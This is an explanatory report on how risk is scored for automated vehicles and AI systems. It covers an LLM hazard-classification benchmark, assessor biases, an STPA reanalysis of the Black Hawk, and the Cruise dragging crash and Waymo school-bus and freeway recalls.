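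The benchmark has two tasks. In the first, a model describes the hazardous event, the hazard and the people at risk. In the second, it assigns the three classes and the integrity level, writes a safety goal and estimates how quickly the car must respond to the fault. The nine models were GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.5-Flash, two versions each of DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.5, GLM-5.1 and MiniMax-M2.7. Each model saw three solved examples and worked both with and without writing out its reasoning first, giving 18 sets of results.

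The main measure is macro-F1. For each class, F1 combines precision (the share of the model's answers of that class that are right) with recall (the share of real cases found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones. The table compares the best model with a program that applies a few fixed rules. For example, the program starts at E4 on city streets and highways and at E3 in car parks, then subtracts one class for bad weather or poor visibility.

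| Score | Best model's macro-F1 | Fixed rules | Model results that the rules beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 0.514 (GPT-5.5) | 0.444 | 12 of 18 |
| Exposure | 0.318 (Qwen3.5-397B) | 0.113 | 0 of 18 |
| Controllability | 0.216 (GPT-5.5) | 0.145 | 13 of 18 |
| Integrity level | 0.261 (GPT-5.5) | 0.171 | 5 of 18 |

Plain accuracy on the integrity level ranged from 13 to 53 per cent, but a model can raise its accuracy by favouring the most common answer. In an invented example where 70 per cent of cases are QM and the rest are levels A to C, a program that always answered QM would be 70 per cent accurate but have a macro-F1 of only 0.21.

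Something similar happened when the models wrote out their reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy rose from 39 to 45 per cent while its macro-F1 fell from 0.259 to 0.202. Across all nine models, the share of level A, B and C hazards wrongly rated QM rose from 15 to 41 per cent. These errors are dangerous because engineers would develop the function without any of the standard's special requirements. A company that chose its prompt by accuracy alone could choose the less safe one.

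Controllability was the hardest score to assign. In one case, a car is slowing down at 40 km/h and a pedestrian or cyclist is crossing 33 metres ahead. The engineers chose C1, which gives level B, and a model chose C3, which gives D. The platoon study's thresholds allow a rough check that ignores the unwanted drive force. A driver who reacts in 1.55 seconds has to brake at 3.9 m/s² to stop in time, which is C1. A reaction time of 2.2 seconds requires 7.2 m/s² (C2), and 2.5 seconds requires 11.8 m/s² (C3). The engineers' C1 seems reasonable for an alert driver, but a reaction less than a second slower is enough to justify the model's C3.

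The paper concludes that models describe hazards plausibly but classify the risk badly, though its results for the descriptions are mixed. The models identified the people at risk almost perfectly in most runs, but the best score for the chain of events leading to the hazard was 0.2 out of 1. Some of the lost marks may be unfair. In one example, the paper criticizes a model for leaving out context such as the road's characteristics. The engineers' version says the road runs downhill, but the printed scenario doesn't mention a slope.

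OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, so these results don't show what the best current models can do. The benchmark also has no score for engineers from another company working from the same inputs. Judging by the pod workshop, they probably wouldn't match the reference answers every time.

### Biases and remedies

*Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) describes how common biases distort AI risk scores. One is anchoring, in which the first number an assessor sees pulls later judgements towards it. For example, someone updating last year's shuttle table may leave the miss rate in class 3 even though new tests point to class 4. Anchoring may also have contributed to the 90 per cent agreement in *SAFARI*, since the reviewers appear to have checked existing scores rather than filled in blank rows.

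The obvious remedy is for assessors to score each hazard alone before they see old scores or talk to each other. The Delphi method does this in its first round, and its anonymity is meant to stop people from deferring to senior colleagues. From the second round on, however, experts see a chart of everyone's answers, which can act as an anchor. An organisation that copies the method should keep the first-round scores, because they show how far apart the assessors were before they saw each other's answers. Neither the Delphi study nor the pod workshop compared independent scoring with open discussion, so they don't show how much scoring alone helps.

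Optimism bias leads people to underestimate how likely things are to go wrong, and commercial pressure adds to it. Khastgir and colleagues note that the car industry always leans towards lower integrity levels because higher ones cost more to develop. Murphy and Matthews propose replacing a single guess about likelihood with questions that have checkable answers, and list 64 factors to ask about, such as the quality of the source data and how often the data drift. For the shuttle, an assessor could ask how many dusk images the test set contains, how many pedestrians the detector missed in them, and when engineers last retrained it. Murphy and Matthews cite research which found that breaking a judgement down like this improves accuracy. The workshop's rules followed a similar idea, and their mixed results suggest that the questions have to cover everything that affects the score.

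Assessors can also score risks too high. Saeri and colleagues point out that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. A project team and an outside panel could therefore err in opposite directions.

Availability bias is the tendency to give too much weight to events that come to mind easily, such as a recent accident in the news. It may have affected the Delphi study, where overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the risks that most concerned experts but twentieth for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that some risks are more salient, but the two rankings also come from different people, because experts scored severity only in their own fields.

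Written reasons help a reviewer tell whether a score rests on data or on a memorable accident. They can also reveal that assessors understood the question differently, which would otherwise look like an ordinary difference of opinion. Comments in the Delphi study showed that experts didn't know how to apply the severity scale to harm suffered by AI systems, so the researchers left those ratings out of their main charts. In the pod workshop, the groups' explanations showed that they had started from different assumptions about the pod and the hazard.

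Clear class definitions can prevent some of these misunderstandings. Jensen, Bird and Nichols (2022), in *Risk Assessment Matrices for Workplace Hazards*, explain that each class needs a text description and a heading that helps assessors tell it from the others. Testing the definitions before use is worthwhile. Six experts who tested the Delphi survey while thinking aloud found the threshold for a "catastrophic" financial loss, 10 billion dollars, too low. The researchers raised it to 100 billion but left the top of the "severe" class at 10 billion, so a loss of 50 billion fits neither class.

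Assessors can also record a range instead of a single class. In the Delphi study, experts divided 100 points among five severity classes according to how likely they thought each one was. Dangerous capabilities and competition between developers had the same average severity, 3.49 out of 5, but the experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5 per cent chance of catastrophic harm and competition 16.6 per cent. A single score would have hidden this difference, although the margins of error overlap.

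The effect can be much larger on the shuttle's tenfold scales. Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent sure that the detector misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000 at dusk (class 3), but sees a 10 per cent chance that it misses 1 in 100 (class 5). The expected miss rate is 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 1 in 900, which is eleven times the rate for class 3. The assessor would have entered class 3 if the table allowed only one class.

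## Misjudged and missing hazards in an army helicopter and two robotaxi fleets

Assessors can agree on a score and still be wrong. Checking the score requires analysing the same system again by another method or comparing the score with what the system later did. Researchers have reanalysed a US Army helicopter by another method. No risk table for Cruise's or Waymo's robotaxis is public, but accident reports and recalls show which hazards such a table would have needed to include.

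### A second analysis of the Black Hawk

The UH-60MU is an upgraded version of the Army's Black Hawk helicopter, with new cockpit displays and fly-by-wire controls, in which computers carry the pilot's commands to the rotors. *A New Approach to Hazard Analysis for Rotorcraft* (Abrecht, Arterburn and colleagues, 2016) compares the helicopter's official safety assessment, which used the Department of Defense standard MIL-STD-882E, with the paper's own analysis. The comparison shows how a risk table treats software errors and human mistakes, which automated vehicles have too. It is no guide to gaps in training data, because the helicopter depends heavily on software but has no learned component.

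The researchers used system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method from the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson that treats accidents as failures of control rather than of parts and assigns no likelihoods. They first list the losses they want to prevent, such as a death, and the hazardous states that can lead to them, such as flying too close to the ground. They then draw the system as a set of human and automatic controllers, with the commands each one gives and the feedback it gets. For each command, they ask when it would be dangerous to give it, omit it, mistime it, or stop it too soon or too late. Finally, they look for reasons a controller might do so. Often the controller's model of the system's state is wrong, even though every part works.

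| Hazard | Official assessment | What the second analysis added |
|---|---|---|
| Displays stop showing the flight state | Catastrophic but improbable | Realistic ways for it to happen without a hardware fault |
| Crew lose contact with the outside | Marginal | The loss can be deadly in some conditions |
| Altitude, heading and airspeed readings fail in poor visibility | Each loss marginal by itself | Several losses together can end in a crash |
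| Rotor blades lose their de-icing | Listed for a damaged auxiliary power unit | Crew may not switch the unit's generator on |

The hazard in the first row looked improbable because, according to Leveson's *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (2019), the official assessors relied on duplicate hardware and rigorous software development. Duplicates don't protect against a design error that they share. Rigorous development makes the code match its requirements, but Leveson argues that almost all software-related accidents come from wrong or incomplete requirements. The "improbable" rating mattered because the standard's matrix rates a catastrophic hazard as medium at that level, serious one level up and high at the three levels above that.

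The official assessment covered only part of the de-icing hazard. The designers had planned for the loss of one of the two main generators, after which the crew have to start a third, driven by the auxiliary power unit, before the de-icing can work. The assessment listed chafing that stops the auxiliary power unit from starting, but it left out a scenario described by Abrecht and colleagues in which nothing else breaks. The crew acknowledge the generator warning in clear air, see no need for the third generator, and later fly into icing conditions without it.

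Lost communication had already contributed to a disaster. In 1994, American fighters shot down two Black Hawks over northern Iraq and killed everyone on board. The helicopter crews and the fighter pilots were on different radio frequencies, so they could not hear each other even with working radios.

The two papers describe some of these entries differently. Abrecht and colleagues report that the official assessors classed the loss of heading information and of communications as marginal, a severity class in the standard. Leveson later lists the same losses as having a relatively low likelihood. If the assessors misjudged severity, better likelihood estimates would not have corrected the error.

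The evidence has other limits. The second team found every hazard that the official assessment listed for the electrical and flight control systems, and others, but it studied only those two systems and included the method's inventor. Leveson calls some of the new scenarios "relatively likely" without giving a rate, which is the kind of judgement the paper criticises. Leveson also describes the evidence as anecdotal. In the most striking anecdote, a naval vessel collided with a nuclear submarine within two months of entering service, in a way that resembled a scenario from an STPA study nobody had acted on.

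### Replacing the likelihood column

Leveson thinks nobody can accurately predict likelihood for a new design, because past failure rates describe other systems in other conditions. The paper proposes scoring the strength of the available controls instead. The best controls are designs that remove the cause, followed by designs that make it rarer, then measures that detect it and limit the damage. A cause that only training and procedures can address gets the worst score.

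*A System-Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (Gregorian and Yoo, 2021), an MIT thesis that Leveson supervised, turns this into numbers. A design change scores 3 points, detection with a response 2, and training or procedures 1. Points from different types of control are added together, but a second control of the same type adds no points. The thesis then pairs each total with a likelihood level from the military standard, so that an organisation can keep its existing matrix.

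| Controls in place | Points | Likelihood level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Frequent |
| Training or procedures | 1 | Probable |
| Detection, with or without training; or a design change alone | 2–3 | Occasional |
| A design change plus one other type | 4–5 | Remote |
| All three types | 6 | Improbable |
| Cause designed out | – | Eliminated |

Gregorian and Yoo cite the 2013 battery fires on Boeing's 787 to support the change. Boeing had predicted one battery failure in 10 million flight hours, but two fires occurred within the first 52,000. At the predicted rate, the expected number of failures in that time was 0.005, and the chance of two or more was about 1 in 74,000.

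The same example is a good argument for keeping likelihood in the table. Two fires in 52,000 hours made it obvious to everyone that the prediction was wrong by a factor of several hundred. If Boeing had recorded only that the battery had a protective design, a warning and a procedure, the fires would not have contradicted any entry.

A score for controls also leaves out how often they have to work. Suppose a dangerous condition arises 1,000 times in an aircraft's life, and a design feature, a warning and the crew's training each stop nine cases in ten. If they work independently, 1,000 × 0.1³ = 1 case gets through. The hazard counts as "improbable" because it has all three types of control, yet the operator should expect it once in each aircraft's life. Analysts also can't add up such scores and compare the total with a target such as the railway's tolerable hazard rate.

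Controls are still worth scoring early, when engineers have no finished design to test. Leveson accepts that engineers can calculate how redundancy affects hardware failures. They can also measure a learned detector's performance. An assessor could score the strength of the controls first and add a rate, with its unit, once tests or operation provide one.

### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

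On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing against the light at Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco. She had passed the lane of a driverless Cruise car when a human driver in the next lane hit her and threw her back into its path. The Cruise car braked but struck her at about 19 mph (30 km/h) and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over, reaching 7.7 mph (12 km/h) and dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries.

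This sequence comes from the California Department of Motor Vehicles order suspending Cruise's permits three weeks later, and from the law firm Quinn Emanuel's January 2024 report for Cruise. The engineering firm Exponent supplied the technical analysis. Exponent found that the car's software had wrongly identified the crash as a side impact, and that Cruise had programmed the car to pull out of traffic after side impacts. A side camera showed the woman's legs, but the software did not classify or track them as a person. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

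Any risk table for a robotaxi would have a row for hitting a pedestrian, but that row does not cover driving off with a person under the car.

| Column | Hits a pedestrian | Moves off with a person under the car |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Another driver throws someone into the lane | Software misidentifies the crash and loses track of the person |
| Asset | Pedestrian on the road | Injured person who can't get away |
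| Hazard rate | Collisions per pedestrian encountered | Wrong departures per collision |
| Magnitude | 30 km/h | 12 km/h, over 6 metres |
| Vulnerability | Depends mainly on impact speed and age | Depends on how the person is trapped and how far the car moves |
| Exposure | Pedestrians encountered per hour | Collisions that leave someone underneath |

An assessor who reused the numbers from the first row would badly underestimate the second. The German curve from the shuttle example describes people whom a car hits once, not people it drags. It gives a 1.5 per cent risk of death at 30 km/h and 0.3 per cent at 12 km/h, so using it here would wrongly rate dragging the woman as the milder event.

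The rows also call for opposite responses. Pulling over lowers the chance that a car stopped in a busy lane is hit from behind, but it endangers a person trapped underneath. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), the safety engineer Philip Koopman criticises the car's actions after the collision as too aggressive. He argues that a "minimal risk condition", the safe state an automated vehicle is supposed to reach after a problem, is not enough of a strategy in a complex situation. He also says a vehicle should recognise and respond to an accident happening next to it. That would add a third row, for the moments between the first collision and the second.

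In November 2023, Cruise recalled the collision detection software in 950 vehicles. It estimated that, without the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven roughly 5 million driverless miles by then. At that rate, the chance of at least one such collision over that distance was between 5 and 39 per cent.

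Much of the second row was filled in with hindsight. Nobody outside Cruise could have entered the mistaken side impact as the source before Exponent examined the data, and the speed, distance and estimated rate became available only after the accident. An analyst could have entered the asset and the vulnerability beforehand, because people were already known to end up under cars. STPA would prompt an analyst to ask when a command to drive is dangerous, and "when someone is under the vehicle" is an obvious answer, though it is easier to say so now.

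The row for dragging a pedestrian could also have stayed missing after the crash, because Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, left out the dragging. In 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty over the omission. Another developer with only those reports would have updated the row for hitting a pedestrian and seen no reason to add one for dragging.

### Waymo and the school buses

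American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, since children may be crossing. Waymo's cars stopped or slowed down, but some then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed on 10 December, explains the cause. Waymo had designed the cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do, and a car waiting at a school bus could then calculate that it was blocking the bus and move out of the way.

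Waymo recorded the first known case on 22 September, found the cause in October and updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The new software prioritizes staying stopped for a school bus over moving out of the way.

There is no single public count of the violations. A Reuters story in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), gives figures from two school districts. The news site Bot Mutiny notes in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) that the total in NHTSA's latest filing is confidential.

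| Who counted | Count |
|---|---|
| Waymo, in the recall report | 12 traffic citations, 25 September to 14 November 2025; no collisions |
| Austin school district | 19 violations |
| Atlanta public schools | 6 violations |
| NHTSA | Total confidential; most after 17 November 2025 |

The first count probably overlaps with the next two, so the table has no total. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the Austin district's complaint that five violations came after Waymo sent it a letter on 5 November with reassurances about software updates. Some of the cars involved may not have had the update yet, since it didn't reach the whole fleet until 17 November.

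On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the fix was adequate. It found that most incidents came after the fix, but the fix could still have reduced how often they happened. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, while the following year had roughly 35 school weeks. If there were 25 incidents before and 30 after (invented figures), the weekly number fell from 2.8 to 0.9. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, but a citation requires someone to report the car, so some violations may be missing from that count.

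At least one later incident had a different source. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US transport accident investigator NTSB, describes an empty Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

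The hazard was the same as in September, but this time a person made the error. On Gregorian and Yoo's scale, the software fix would score 3 points and the remote check 2. A total of 5 corresponds to "remote", the second-lowest likelihood level short of elimination. The scale does not account for the possibility that the remote check could itself send the car past the bus.

As with Cruise, only part of a reconstructed row could have come from an assessor working before the first incident.

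| Column | Entry | Available beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Software calculates that the car is blocking the bus | No, Waymo found it in October 2025 |
| Asset | Child crossing to or from the bus | Yes |
| Hazard rate | Violations per stopped bus encountered | No, and outsiders still lack the number of encounters |
| Magnitude | Speed at which the car could hit a child | Partly, from the street's speed limit |
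| Vulnerability | Chance that a child dies at that speed | Yes, from crash data |
| Exposure | Children crossing near a Waymo car at a stopped bus | Yes, from bus timetables and fleet data |

Waymo noted in the recall report that the sensors for detecting and avoiding people still worked while the cars passed the buses. That lowers the chance that a violation ends in a collision, but not to zero, because a bus can hide a child. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries, and no school bus was involved. NHTSA opened a separate investigation into that accident.

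### The same flaw in every car

The recall report gives the share of the 3,067 vehicles with the defect as 100 per cent. With a worn brake part, the share might be 1 per cent, and the other cars would be safe. The expected number of violations a week is:

N = n × f × b × q

where n is the number of vehicles, f the share with the flaw, b the stopped buses that each vehicle encounters in a week, and q the chance that a flawed car passes one. Suppose that b is 1 and q is 1 in 1,000. With the flaw in 1 per cent of the cars, the fleet passes a bus about once in 33 weeks. With the flaw in all of them, it happens three times a week.

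The release therefore raises both the hazard rate and the exposure. The hazard rate per bus rises when a car receives the software, and more children come within reach of a flawed car as more cars receive it. An assessor who scored the two columns separately might leave exposure unchanged, because the numbers of buses and cars had not changed.

The likelihood level also depends on whether the assessor counts per vehicle or per fleet. With the same invented numbers, a single car would pass a bus once in 1,000 school weeks, or about 28 years. MIL-STD-882E describes each likelihood level for both a single item and a fleet, and robotaxi tables need the fleet version. At Cruise's estimated rate, a fleet that drives 2 million miles a week, as Waymo's did in October 2025, would have an accident of that type every 5 to 50 weeks.

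Shared software also makes bad outcomes more extreme. If each of 3,067 cars had its own 10 per cent chance of a flaw, between about 270 and 340 would almost always have it. If one release has a 10 per cent chance of a flaw, either no car has it or all 3,067 do. The average is 307 in both cases, so a table of averages can't tell them apart. (The dependence here is between vehicles, not between the redundant channels of one train or car.)

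NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns Waymo cars that drove into freeway construction zones. It lists one event on 11 April, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. If those 13 events had been independent and spread evenly over the 38 days, the chance of seven or more on a given day would have been about 1 in 12 million. More likely, cars with the same software met the same kind of closure and made the same mistake.

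A software update can change any row of the risk table that depends on the software, including rows for functions the engineers didn't touch. Before August 2025, the feature that made cars move out of the way had caused no known problems at school buses. It began causing them after a change to the prediction software, which the car also relies on near cyclists, ambulances and people at crossings. The fix needs the same scrutiny as the update, because a car that now stays put for a school bus may block a fire engine, which the original feature was meant to prevent.

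### When to reopen a row

After each new release, assessors should reopen every row that depends on the changed component, which for prediction software is most of the table. They can reassess these rows without starting again by rerunning recorded encounters through the new software and looking for changes in behaviour. Evidence from actual driving takes longer to collect. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the software commits fewer than 1 violation per 1,000 buses, a developer needs about 3,000 encounters without a violation. If each car meets one bus a week, the full fleet can reach that number in a week, but this exposes every child the cars meet to a possible flaw. A trial on 5 per cent of the cars would expose far fewer children but take about 20 weeks, by which time the developer may have replaced the software.

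A new city changes the exposure and can add sources of hazard. In Phoenix, Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving until it had made changes, including better awareness of closures. A month later, cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software in June and resumed on 25 June. The hazard came back in the autumn. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports another recall over closed freeway lanes and one over manual traffic control. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they covered all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles. A low score from Phoenix should not have been applied to California, or a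 low score from June kept until November without new evidence.

A near miss should prompt a review of the hazard's row in the risk table. One of the Austin videos showed a Waymo car passing a bus while a student was still in the road, according to a letter that Government Technology quotes. NHTSA opened its first investigation of this behavior, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), after a single media report from Atlanta. Since the fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week, the agency reasoned that earlier incidents of the same kind were likely. A developer can apply the same reasoning to its own fleet. For example, if outsiders notice one violation in ten, one report implies about ten violations.

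An operator can reduce exposure before engineers find the source of a hazard. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stay away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure that its cars would obey the law, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In that case, 56 days passed between the first known event and the end of the software update. Waymo acted faster on floods. On 20 April 2026, an empty car detected deep water on a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove in. The same day, Waymo began keeping its cars away from places and weather with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles, calls this an interim remedy. It lowered the exposure score at once but did not change the hazard rate per flooded road, so the hazard's row in the risk table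 should remain open until the permanent fix has passed its own tests.
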